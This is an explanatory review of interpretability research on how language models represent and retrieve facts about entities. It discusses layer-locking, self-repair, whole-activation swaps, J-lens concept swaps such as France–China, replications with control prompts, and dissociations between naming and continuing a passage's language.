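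Hernandez and colleagues also used the maps in reverse to edit a subject. To make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they calculated the change to his vector that would turn "trumpet" into "guitar" under the map. They compared this edit with replacing the entire vector with that of a guitarist, Cat Stevens, which they treated as the best an edit could do. For some relations, the edit worked as well as the full replacement. A full swap can therefore change an answer even if only the part of the vector about instruments matters. A test of whether the edit is that selective would also have to check that Davis's birthplace and other attributes stay the same.

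Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found more direct signs of a bundle of attributes in Pythia-2.8B. They measured how much each attention head added to the score of each possible answer, and whether the contribution came from the subject or the relation. The heads they called subject heads extracted the same attributes regardless of the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promoted "basketball". Another promoted a range of facts about countries, including their currencies and cities.

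Relation heads, by contrast, promoted many capitals when the question was about capitals, regardless of the country. Other heads combined both effects, and the MLPs at the final token also raised the scores of many answers of the right type. The correct answer scored highest because both the subject and the relation raised its score. Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of prompts, but their result matters for interpreting a swap. If the relation already raises the scores of Paris and Beijing above those of other words, the new entity vector only has to raise Beijing above the other capitals, and a modest trace of "Beijing" in that vector might be enough.

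By the middle layers, the activation for France may already contain the answers to several possible questions about the country, such as Paris for its capital and French for its language. In "The capital of France is", the relation comes before the country, so the vector at "France" can depend on the question and might contain Paris but not French. To test whether the activation contains the full set of answers, researchers should use prompts that name the country first.

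This account may fit newer models less well. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-type models, but found that attention mattered more than MLPs in Qwen-based ones. Layers also don't always add facts steadily. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. GPT-2, on which much of the standard account is based, was one of the two exceptions. In models with this pattern of reversal, an activation copied from one layer includes material that the next layer would normally remove.

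### Locking and isolating Angela Merkel

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied how many layers a model needs to turn a name into an answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they selected 2,000 prompts with a one-token answer that the model got right. They illustrate their method with the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

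An operation called "lock" finds the layer after which the name needs no more processing. It copies the activations at "Angela Merkel" after some layer into every later layer at the same tokens, so the rest of the model can read only a frozen version of the name. If the name is locked too early, the model produces something like "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which the name can be locked and the model still answers "German". Across all prompts, the earliest such layer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, although a few prompts needed 15 or 20 layers.

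Their other operation, isolate, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough. It uses a second prompt with a different answer, "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is". Merkel's activations go through only the chosen layers, each passing its output directly to the next chosen layer. The skipped layers receive Gates's activations, so anything other tokens read from those layers is about Gates.

Hochman and colleagues used isolate to search for a path, meaning a set of layers that is enough to produce the answer and from which no layer can be removed. The search starts with the word vectors and always makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the example, Merkel's word vectors can go straight to layer 4, but sending them to layer 5 changes the answer to "English". The output of layer 4 can then skip to layer 8.

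Counting the word vectors, the average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. About a third of Llama's paths and 79 per cent of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. Most facts therefore needed several layers, but not every layer up to the point where the answer became available. This may help explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not where other methods locate it.

The search for these primary paths had to stop at the layer found by locking. When Hochman and colleagues let it continue to the end of the model, they found a different path for 80.1 per cent of prompts in Llama and 82.7 per cent in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer, averaging 9.5 steps in Llama and 10.5 in Qwen, and ended on average at layers 13.9 and 18.1. For about a third of prompts, they could join the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

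These results show that a model computes one fact about one person redundantly, but they don't show that Merkel's activation contains several copies of her identity, or that questions about her language and her profession use different copies.

Hochman and colleagues then tested the finished representation at the end of each path. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the model did not give the original answer.

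| Intervention at the name | Llama, primary | Llama, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockout: Gates replaces Merkel after the path ends | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Downstream injection: Gates up to the end of the path, finished Merkel representation afterwards | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Finished Merkel representation in every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

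The knockout failures show that the model still needs to read the name after the path ends. Downstream injection is more relevant here because it substitutes one entity for another. The model begins with Bill Gates and then receives Merkel's finished representation, which should change the answer to "German". On primary paths, injection failed for 44.5 per cent of prompts in Llama and 56.1 per cent in Qwen.

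Yet the same kind of representation had been enough to produce the answer when the earlier layers had also processed Merkel. Other tokens had probably already picked up information from the name before the substitution. In a separate test, 50.1 per cent of Llama's primary paths and 63.8 per cent of Qwen's had at least one layer that needed to pass correct information to later tokens. About 15 per cent of all paths needed this as early as the first layer. Later tokens can therefore hold copies of the information almost immediately, and replacing the whole activation at the name a few layers further on will miss them.

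Hochman and colleagues also looked for a stage at which the model has identified the entity. They used Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into an unrelated prompt designed to make the model describe the entity. This produced the full name from some point along only 12.9 per cent of Llama's primary paths and 9.1 per cent of Qwen's. We might expect a higher rate if the model always identified Angela Merkel before retrieving facts about her. A model could plausibly answer "German" from the surname alone. But the low rate may also reflect the limits of Patchscopes, especially as the activations came from runs in which the name had skipped layers.

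The researchers caution that models may not use the alternative paths in an unperturbed run. The later layers may simply retain an ability left over from training. The depth of the paths also depended on which activations filled the skipped layers. With Merkel's most recent activations instead of Gates's, the paths were about as long but ended three or four layers later. However, the search probably missed some paths because it always took the longest jump available.

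### Self-repair and what it does to the evidence

Earlier work on GPT-2 small found "backup heads", attention heads that take over when researchers remove the heads that normally perform a task. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour during factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter model. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the answer's logit. The total effect is how far the logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output and let the rest of the model respond.

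For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, though it should usually be larger because removing a layer also removes information that later layers use. In one example, when McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more to the answer. Some later MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored most of the lost logit.

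Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and ordinary text. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

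Some of this compensation comes from normalization rather than backups. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a useful head tends to shorten the stream, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30 per cent of the self-repair of direct effects.

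A more recent explanation is that components which seem to step in were working against the removed one all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied models judging whether statements were true or false. They varied the signal in the one or two most important neurons and measured how much each later component $r$ supported the original verdict:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

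Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the signal is removed and −1 when the opposite signal replaces it. The term $\mathrm{own}_r$ is the component's support when the signal is absent, and $\gamma_r$ is its fixed response to the signal. If $\mathrm{own}_r$ is 0 and $\gamma_r$ is −2, the component normally opposes the verdict by 2. Removing the signal ends that opposition, which looks like repair even though no backup has become active. Swapping in the opposite signal makes the component support the original verdict by 2, so it also counteracts the swap.

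Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a clearly non-zero slope, and 52 of those opposed the signal. The researchers chose components associated with words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, the result complicates counting copies of an entity, because if removing one representation of France barely affects the answer, the model may have a backup copy, or other components may have stopped opposing the answer. To look for backups, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) recommends removing the main circuit first and then checking which previously weak components have become important.

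Self-repair makes ablation understate a component's normal role. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the head appears to contribute 0.2 when it really contributes 0.5. Patching can overstate that role, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit with two sufficient sites, where restoring either site recovers the answer even if the model normally relies on the other. The alternative paths raise the same problem, because they show what later layers can do with Merkel's name when earlier layers contain Gates.

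### What a whole-activation swap locates

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, swapped whole activations at different depths in four models, including Llama 3 8B. The prompts covered capitals, languages, plurals, past tenses and chemical symbols. In the early and middle layers, replacing the vector at the entity's name produced the new entity's answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases. In the late layers, this fell to 2 to 4 per cent. Swaps at the final token succeeded in about 2 per cent of cases in the early layers and 88 to 97 per cent in the late ones.

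These success rates are much higher than those for downstream injection. Agarwal let later layers process the new vector as usual, whereas Hochman and colleagues held it fixed. Agarwal also used mostly countries and common words, which may be easier to transfer than the names in Hochman and colleagues' dataset.

In the middle layers, the final token encoded the question but not yet the entity. Agarwal took its activation from a prompt about Japan's language and inserted it into a prompt about France's capital. At the most effective layer in each model, 79 to 86 per cent of such swaps made the model answer the new question about the original country, as in "French". At most 11 per cent produced the answer for the other country, as in "Japanese". A researcher who swapped only this token could wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of the country at that depth.

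Agarwal's results suggest that entity information moves to the final token around layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. In the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, Hochman and colleagues found that the name was typically ready by about layer 5. Between those layers, a swap at the name could transfer the country's identity, a set of finished answers, or both. The swap also succeeds in the earliest layers, where enrichment has barely begun, because the model can then load the new country's facts itself. High success rates throughout this range therefore can't distinguish a shared variable from a set of finished answers.

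When the prompt supplies the fact, the information can take a different route. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*, a 2026 study of two small Qwen models, used a prompt that gave a dog's name as Pepper and then asked about the dog. The researchers patched activations from this run into one where the name was Rocky. Patching the later word "dog" had no effect, but patching the position of the name at any layer except the late ones completely changed the answer. The models had not loaded the name into "dog" the way they load stored facts into "France".

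Swapping a whole activation can locate the tokens and layers through which information about an entity passes. But the swap replaces everything at the chosen site together, so it can't show how many representations of the entity were there or which of them the model used to answer each question.

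## Replacing one concept vector under many different questions

The France–China experiment by Gurnee and colleagues exchanges only two directions in the activation, so it changes much less than a whole swap does. Everything else stays in place, including any information about Paris or the euro already in the vector at "France". If the model kept a separate representation of the country for each question, we might expect this exchange to affect only one of them. Whether that is right depends on where the two directions come from.

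### From an averaged Jacobian to a vector for "France"

Gurnee and colleagues wanted one vector per word that captures the model's disposition to say that word, now or later. They started from the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that shows how much each number in the final residual stream at token $t'$ changes for a small change in each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. Token $t'$ is either $t$ itself or a later token.

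A Jacobian computed on one prompt mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever it is doing with the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general disposition, they averaged over pairs of tokens in a thousand passages of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Leaving out normalisation, the model scores a word $w$ by taking the dot product of its final vector with a fixed vector for that word, $u_w$. If a researcher adds a small vector $\delta$ at layer $\ell$, the final vector moves by $J_\ell\delta$ on average, and the score of $w$ changes by

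$$u_w \cdot J_\ell\,\delta = (J_\ell^\top u_w)\cdot\delta.$$

The bracketed term, $v_w = J_\ell^\top u_w$, is the J-lens vector for $w$ at that layer. Among small pushes of equal length, the one along $v_{\text{France}}$ raises the average score of "France" the most. Murphy and Brostow (2026) give the same derivation in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* and apply it to 45 open-weight language and vision models.

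The definition of a J-lens vector doesn't refer to capitals, languages or continents. The vector comes only from the tendency to say one word, whereas the learned maps that Sutter and colleagues criticised were trained on the same answers they were meant to explain. If swapping the vectors for "France" and "China" makes the model say "Beijing", the vectors have predicted a result they weren't fitted to.

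The definition finds the vector that most effectively pushes the model towards the word "France", which may differ from the vector that the model itself adds when it reads "France". Murphy and Brostow also point out that activations and J-lens vectors transform differently when we describe a layer in new coordinates, so adding one to the other gives a result that depends on the coordinates. A J-lens swap can therefore put the model in a state that no prompt about China would produce. Still, Gurnee and colleagues found J-lens vectors more effective than those from the logit lens, which uses $u_w$ itself as the vector at every layer, and the tuned lens, which trains a map to predict the model's final output. On two-hop questions, removing the J-lens vector disturbed the output about twice as much as removing either of the others.

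### Exchanging two coordinates

To swap two concepts, Gurnee and colleagues put their vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix, $V = [v_{\text{France}}\; v_{\text{China}}]$. They then work out how much of each vector the activation contains:

$$c = V^\dagger h,$$

where $V^\dagger$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. The two numbers in $c$ are the amounts of the two vectors that together come closest to $h$. The swap exchanges them:

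$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where $\sigma$ reverses the order of the two numbers.

Take an invented activation with only three numbers. Let $v_{\text{France}} = (1, 0, 0)$ and $v_{\text{China}} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, which overlap, as the vectors for two countries probably would. Let

$$h = 2\,v_{\text{France}} + 0.5\,v_{\text{China}} + (0,0,3) = (2.3,\; 0.4,\; 3).$$

Plain dot products would give 2.3 for France and 1.7 for China, because some of the France vector also counts towards China. The pseudoinverse corrects for the overlap and recovers $c = (2, 0.5)$. Exchanging the two amounts gives

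$$h' = 0.5\,v_{\text{France}} + 2\,v_{\text{China}} + (0,0,3) = (1.7,\; 1.6,\; 3).$$

The third number stays at 3. If a further copy of the country were stored there, the swap would miss it.

Multiplying out the formula gives a simpler version:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{France}} - c_{\text{China}})\,(v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}}).$$

The swap therefore pushes the activation from France towards China. The size of the push is the amount of France in the activation minus the amount of China, which is 1.5 in the example. If the activation held 0.6 of France and 0.5 of China, the size would be 0.1, and the swap would change very little.

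Gurnee and colleagues also ran a double-strength version, which subtracts twice as much of the source and adds twice as much of the target. In the example this gives $(1.1, 2.8, 3)$, with coefficients of −1 for France and 3.5 for China. This is no longer an exchange, because the France coefficient is negative and the China coefficient is larger than either original coefficient.

### Sixteen functions and 192 swaps

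Gurnee and colleagues used four categories in the main experiment: countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four members and four functions, where a function is an unfinished sentence such as "the capital of … is". The four members of a category form 12 ordered pairs of source and target. Testing each pair on all four of its category's functions gave 192 trials across the four categories. A trial succeeded if the right answer for the target became the model's most likely next token.

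The swap succeeded in 76 of the 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Success varied greatly by category. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and swaps between number words in none. Swaps between months sometimes succeeded and swaps between animals rarely did; together they account for the remaining 34 successes, in 96 trials. When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the original answer, often with the target's answer further down its list of candidates.

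The country result is strong and bears most directly on France and China. Each of the four country functions must depend on something that overlaps with the direction for saying the country's name. The result also counts against the answer bundle. The swap does not deliberately change a "Paris" direction, so if the model had already looked up the capital before the swapped layers and relied on that stored answer, it should have kept answering "Paris".

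Gurnee and colleagues found that success depended on how strongly the source concept was present before the replacement. They measured this strength as the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the source's J-lens vector, averaged over the tokens where the model reads the concept and where it gives the answer. Countries scored highest and number words lowest.

Part of this relationship follows from the formula. If the activation contains little of the source vector, the swap changes the activation only slightly, and such a small change will often fail even if the model uses exactly that direction. The 25 extra successes at double strength fit this explanation. For number words, Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the model may compute with small numbers outside the J-lens directions, or that its working representation of a number may not align with the vector for the number's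 name. None of these explanations requires separate copies for separate questions, so the failures are poor evidence of duplication.

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deleted J-lens vectors instead of swapping them. They removed the ten most active vectors at every token, sparing those for words the model was about to say. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely moved, but scores on TriviaQA, which asks open trivia questions, fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers list one-step factual recall among the tasks that can proceed without these vectors, although the France–China swap changes a one-step fact. These findings are compatible because a swap adds evidence for China, while a deletion only removes evidence for France. A second route to "Paris" might be enough to produce the answer after a deletion but be outweighed by the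 added evidence for China after a swap. The 42 successes out of 48 therefore don't establish that the model normally needs the country's vector to name its capital.

### What "together" requires

The France example is striking because the answers change together, but the count of 76 includes each function separately. An ordered pair, such as France to China, succeeds jointly if it succeeds on all four functions of its category. The experiment contained 48 ordered pairs. Gurnee and colleagues show the result of every trial in an appendix but do not give a total for joint success.

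If every trial succeeded independently with probability 76/192, all four answers would change for

$$\left(\tfrac{76}{192}\right)^4 \approx 2.5\%$$

of pairs, or about one pair in the whole experiment. That sounds like a low bar, and almost any real result would clear it. However, the calculation assumes that countries and number words have the same success rate, when one category succeeded 88 per cent of the time and the other never did. Giving each category its own rate raises the expected number of joint successes even if the four functions within a category have nothing to do with one another.

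| Assumed success rates, with independent trials | Pairs on which all four answers change | Expected number out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 76/192 in every category | 2.5% | 1.2 |
| 101/192 in every category (double strength) | 7.7% | 3.7 |
| Separate rates by category, months and animals equal | 15% | 7.4 |
| Separate rates by category, all 34 remaining successes in months | 21% | 10.1 |

The true figure under independence lies between the last two rows, since months did better than animals. Differences between categories would explain all of the joint successes if there were eight, without a shared variable. That count could be mistaken for evidence of a shared variable if it were compared with the first row, because it is nearly seven times the number expected there.

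The fairer comparison is within countries. If the trials were independent, a success rate of 42/48 would give about seven of the 12 pairs in which all four answers changed. Whatever the mechanism, the actual number must be between six and ten, because the six failures affect at least two pairs and at most six. Joint success was therefore common, and the France example was not an exception. But the swaps succeeded too often for this count to show whether the failures had a common cause.

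A weaker swap would make a common cause much easier to detect. If only half the country trials succeeded, and did so independently, all four answers would change for just 6 per cent of pairs.

### Concepts that the prompt never names

The prompt "The capital of France is" includes the country, but Gurnee and colleagues also tested two-hop questions, where the model has to work out the concept before using it. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although that word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

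A repeat of the experiment used 50 two-hop prompts and replaced each true intermediate with a random concept from the same category. The swap made the new answer the most likely one in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

The model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this because the vector for "spider" might contain some "8" and the vector for "ant" some "6", in which case swapping them would insert the new answer directly. They compared swapping the intermediate with swapping the answer itself, over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate's vector worked through a hidden answer, both swaps should take effect at the same depth, but the intermediate swap took effect a median of about 17 per cent earlier.

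An arithmetic example shows more directly that the substituted vector does not carry its own answer. Sonnet 4.5 computes $(4+17)\times 2+7$ through the intermediate values 21 and 42, and both appear in the J-lens. When the researchers swapped 42 for 63, the probability of 70, the sum of 63 and 7, rose sharply. When they swapped 21 for the same 63, the probability of 133 rose instead, because the model still doubled the number before adding 7.

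This result also helps explain why swapping number words at normal strength never worked in the main experiment. The J-lens vectors for numbers can affect later computation when the model has calculated the number itself. But swapping the 17 or the 4 in the same sum had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition without these vectors. Since the model can use J-lens vectors for the same kind of concept at some steps and not others, a conclusion about "the model's representation of numbers" would have to specify the step.

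### Which part of the concept matters

J-lens vectors account for only a small part of an activation, so the rest could hold a second, equally effective representation of the concept. Gurnee and colleagues looked for one by building a vector for each unstated intermediate concept without using the J-lens.

For China, for example, they would take a set of prompts that imply the country through different clues and ask different questions about it. They averaged the activations over such a set and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They then split the result into two parts. The first, which they call the J-space component, was the best approximation they could find using at most 25 J-lens vectors with positive weights. It typically explained 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance. The second was the remainder.

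On 90 two-hop prompts, they swapped one part at a time:

| What the swap exchanged | Trials in which the answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| The two words' own J-lens vectors | 60% |
| The J-space component of the concept vector | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space component clamped | 6% |

Replacing the remainder works less than half as well, even though it contains most of the variance. Clamping removes most of this effect, so the effect must pass largely through the J-space. The most likely explanation is that later layers recompute the concept from the altered remainder and write the result back in J-lens form.

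This is the paper's best evidence that a two-hop question depends on one representation rather than several parallel ones. If the remainder held a backup copy that later computation could read directly, clamping the J-space component should not have disabled it. The remainder behaves like a source and the J-space component like its downstream copy, which the second hop reads.

Two features of the method weaken the conclusion. First, the component can combine up to 25 vectors, so the "one representation" may have parts, and different questions might use different parts. Second, the J-lens picks out directions that strongly affect the output, so the comparison favors a component made from them over the remainder. The advantage is only partial, because the directions are derived from the tendency to say "China", while the test measures answers such as "Beijing". Testing for separate copies for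 different uses would require swapping only some of the vectors and checking whether one kind of answer changes without the others.

Swaps also work with vectors other than J-lens vectors. J-lens vectors exist only for single tokens, so Gurnee and colleagues built a second kind from passages written so that a given word would come next. Swapping the Tchaikovsky vector of this kind with the Beethoven one changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German". On single-token concepts, the two kinds of vector did about equally well. A successful swap therefore shows that a vector overlaps with the representation the model uses, but not which of several overlapping vectors is closest to it.

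### A "Frenchness" direction

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the work and published their reviews as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reviewer, Neel Nanda, leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the guide to activation patching discussed earlier.

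Nanda was persuaded by the main claim, that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the J-lens gives useful though imperfect access to it. He expects shared directions because many circuits may need to produce or use a concept such as "basketball", and it is efficient for them all to use one direction for it, much as good code has clear interfaces between its parts. He adds that if only one circuit produces a concept and only one other reads it, the pair might well use a private direction. On this view, a model would contain both shared and private representations, and a swap along the shared direction would miss the private ones.

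Nanda also sets out the main alternative to a real two-step lookup. Suppose the model has a general direction for Frenchness, and that

$$\text{France} \approx \text{Frenchness} + \text{country}, \qquad \text{Paris} \approx \text{Frenchness} + \text{capital}.$$

When asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, the model could detect in parallel that champagne is French and that the answer should be a capital, then add these two signals. It would not need to identify France and then look up its capital.

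The swap could imitate a lookup just by tilting the output towards Chinese things. It pushes the activation along China minus France. The "country" parts cancel, which leaves Chineseness minus Frenchness, and adding that to Paris gives Beijing. The answers about languages and currencies also change if the words for them have the same structure. Every question would share the Frenchness direction, but no later step would have to read a country and retrieve a fact about it.

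Nanda thinks it is unlikely that the vectors for France and Paris both mostly represent Frenchness in the Claude models, because swapping the intermediate was clearly more effective than swapping the answer in the layers where the model was probably still working out the answer. If both vectors mostly represented Frenchness, the two swaps should have worked about equally well in those layers. The same comparison is also evidence against the simpler idea that the two vectors happen to be similar.

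Nanda's own replication was less favourable. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he used 25 passages to build a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. On two-hop factual questions, swapping the intermediate had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, because the questions Qwen could manage included pairs like France and Paris, which may be related by simple addition. The team reproduced the experiments in which a concept in one language affects an answer in another. Their attempts to replicate the poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, and Nanda says the cause could be the team's own errors or a weaker model.

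If his suspicion is right, it also affects the original France–China experiment. Countries and their capitals are the textbook example of words related by addition, and countries were by far the most successful category. The comparison of depths is evidence against Frenchness, but it comes from the two-hop prompts, so it doesn't show what happened in the one-step country prompts. The spider and arithmetic cases are harder to explain by addition, since the number 8 isn't specific to spiders.

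Researchers could measure how much simple addition contributes. Murphy and Brostow show that a small push along one word's J-lens vector should change any other word's score in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. Applied to the swap, the expected gain of "Beijing" over "Paris" is proportional to

$$(v_{\text{Beijing}} - v_{\text{Paris}})\cdot(v_{\text{China}} - v_{\text{France}}).$$

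If this direct push accounted for most of the observed change, the swap would be poor evidence of a lookup. For the change to be much larger than the direct push, later layers must have processed the new country.

### What averaging could merge

The other rival explanation depends on $J_\ell$ being an average over contexts. Suppose the model keeps several copies of the country concept, and the context determines which copy leads it to say "France". The Jacobian for each context would point towards a different copy, and the average of these Jacobians would point towards all of them. A single swap would then change every copy, as a difference-of-means swap does in the toy model with separate readers.

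Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, examined what remains when Jacobians are averaged over prompts. Across tens of layers, the Jacobians of individual prompts increasingly differ, so they mostly cancel out in the average. In Qwen3.6-27B, carrying an activation forward 39 layers with the averaged matrix recovered the model's top prediction only 2 per cent of the time. But the same matrix still carried the concept "Italy" in a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot". They conclude that averaging preserves only the few directions that different prompts share.

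That makes a merged vector less likely, but doesn't exclude it. The average of four copies at right angles to one another would still be half as long as each copy and point partly towards all of them.

The definition of the J-lens limits which copies the average could merge. A copy enters the vector for "France" only if increasing it makes the model more likely to say "France" in some context. A copy used only to look up capitals would raise the score of "Paris" instead and contribute little to $v_{\text{France}}$. So for averaging to explain the country results, each copy would have to contribute both to its own kind of answer and to saying the country's name. That is possible, but more complicated than separate copies alone.

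When Gurnee and colleagues averaged over only ten passages instead of a thousand, the J-lens still found unspoken intermediates better than the logit and tuned lenses did. This is only weak evidence against the idea that averaging merges several copies of a concept into one vector, because even one passage of 128 tokens contains many contexts. A stronger test would average only over prompts about capitals and test the resulting vectors on questions about language. If averaging had merged several copies, vectors computed from one kind of prompt should lose their effect on other kinds of questions.

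Gurnee and colleagues also looked in the weights for evidence that many components read the same vector. Through most of the middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens vectors more strongly than random directions, up to about ten times as much. A direction that many components read should be amplified in this way. However, the measurement covers the whole vocabulary and the entire MLP, so it can't identify the components that retrieve capitals or show that they read the same vector as those that retrieve languages.

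### Replications and the Germany control

*JLence*, a small independent reproduction on open-weight models, repeated the France–China swap on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Gemma-2-9b. A single swap again changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency. Gemma gave "Paris" a probability of 0.45 before the swap and "Beijing" 0.42 after it. When asked about the language, it gave "French" 0.63 before the swap and "Mandarin" 0.64 after it.

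The reproduction also applied the France–China swap to a prompt about Germany, where an exchange specific to France should do nothing.

| Model | Effect of the France–China swap on Germany's capital |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | "Berlin" fell from 0.48 to 0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Beijing" reached only about 0.005 |
| Gemma-2-9b | "Berlin" at 0.58 gave way to "Beijing" at 0.72 |

In two of the three models, the swap replaced something broader than France, and *JLence* describes the Gemma edit as turning a European country into China. The swap formula suggests why. If the France vector contains a large European part, an activation for Germany will also seem to contain more of the France vector than the China vector, and the swap will push it towards China. All four answers can then change together because the model shares a representation of *some European country*, while whatever distinguishes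 France from Germany is stored elsewhere, perhaps separately for each use. An entity substitution is hard to interpret without control prompts about other countries, which are easy to run. In Claude, swaps between countries usually produced the right answer for the specific target, but this tests what the swap adds, not whether it removes only the source country.

Other attempts have had mixed results. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens*, an online tool with lenses for dozens of open models, warns that swaps easily overshoot in smaller models and may have to cover fewer layers. *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2.

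Wang and Reid reran all the experiments, including swaps under several functions, on Qwen3.6-27B and on two looped models, which pass each activation through the same layers several times. In all three models, interventions along J-lens vectors changed the output in the ways expected from the concepts. One looped model, Ouro-2.6B, runs its 48 layers four times, and an intervention there lasted only if the researchers maintained it through every remaining loop. Otherwise, the next loop tended to reconstruct the original concept.

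A transformer's later layers can recompute a concept from whatever a swap left unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues applied the France–China swap at every token throughout a band of layers, so if the model rebuilt "France" along the same direction at another token or a later layer in the band, the swap replaced that version too. This makes the swap more effective, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the model uses one lasting representation or a series of downstream copies. Applying the swap at a single layer, and then at a single token, would show how much of the effect depends on replacing the later versions.

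## Tasks and languages that follow or ignore the same substitution

Most of the experiments described so far swapped an entity and tested the model with questions about its attributes, such as a country's capital or currency. When several of these answers follow the swap, the model could be using one shared variable or several copies that change together. A task that needs the same information but whose answer doesn't follow the swap is more informative.

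### The logic of dissociation

Neuropsychologists call such a pattern a dissociation. Patients with blindsight can guess the location of an object in a damaged part of their visual field more accurately than chance, while reporting that they see nothing. Information about the object must guide their guesses without reaching whatever produces their reports. Gurnee and colleagues compare their experiments to this case.

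If two tasks depend on the same fact and a substitution changes a language model's answer on only one of them, the other task must have another source for the fact.

A task unaffected by the swap might draw on the same kind of representation at a token the researcher left alone, or on the words of the prompt, rather than on a dedicated copy. The task might also use the swapped vector but have too much other evidence for the swap to change the outcome. With invented numbers, suppose Spanish leads French by 5 logits when a model names the language of a passage, and by 20 when it chooses the passage's next word. A swap that shifts both comparisons by 8 logits toward French makes the model answer "French" but continue writing in Spanish, although the swap shifted both tasks' logits equally. Researchers can detect this by measuring how far the logits moved as well as which answer won.

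A double dissociation would be stronger evidence of duplicated representations. In this example, it would require one intervention that changes the language the model names but not the language it writes in, and another that does the reverse. If writing were merely harder to disturb than naming, no intervention should change only the language the model writes in.

### A Spanish passage that the model calls French

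Gurnee and colleagues looked for dissociations using eight short prose passages, none of which named its own language. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 four kinds of task: naming the language, answering a question that depended on it, continuing the text, and saying whether the passage switched languages partway through. In every case, they swapped the J-lens vectors for the true language and another language at the question's tokens.

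When Spanish was exchanged for French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its word for "hello" changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer about the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. However, it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text.

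The pattern held across the eight passages. In naming and inference, the model's answers matched the swapped-in language on nearly every trial, while the swap hardly affected continuation and detection. The name of the language appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks, so the model formed this representation even when it didn't have to name the language. In their commentary, Dehaene and Naccache see a division between routine and non-routine processing.

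The choice of tokens leaves a simpler explanation open. The swap didn't directly alter the passage's tokens, which still carried plenty of evidence of Spanish. To continue the text, the model could attend to those tokens and perhaps read the same "Spanish" direction there. Each Spanish word it wrote would then be further evidence that the next should be Spanish. The model could likewise have detected the inserted French sentence while processing it. It could also have used the unpatched passage to name the language, but its answer followed the swap. The tasks therefore do differ in where they get the language, but this doesn't show whether they use different representations.

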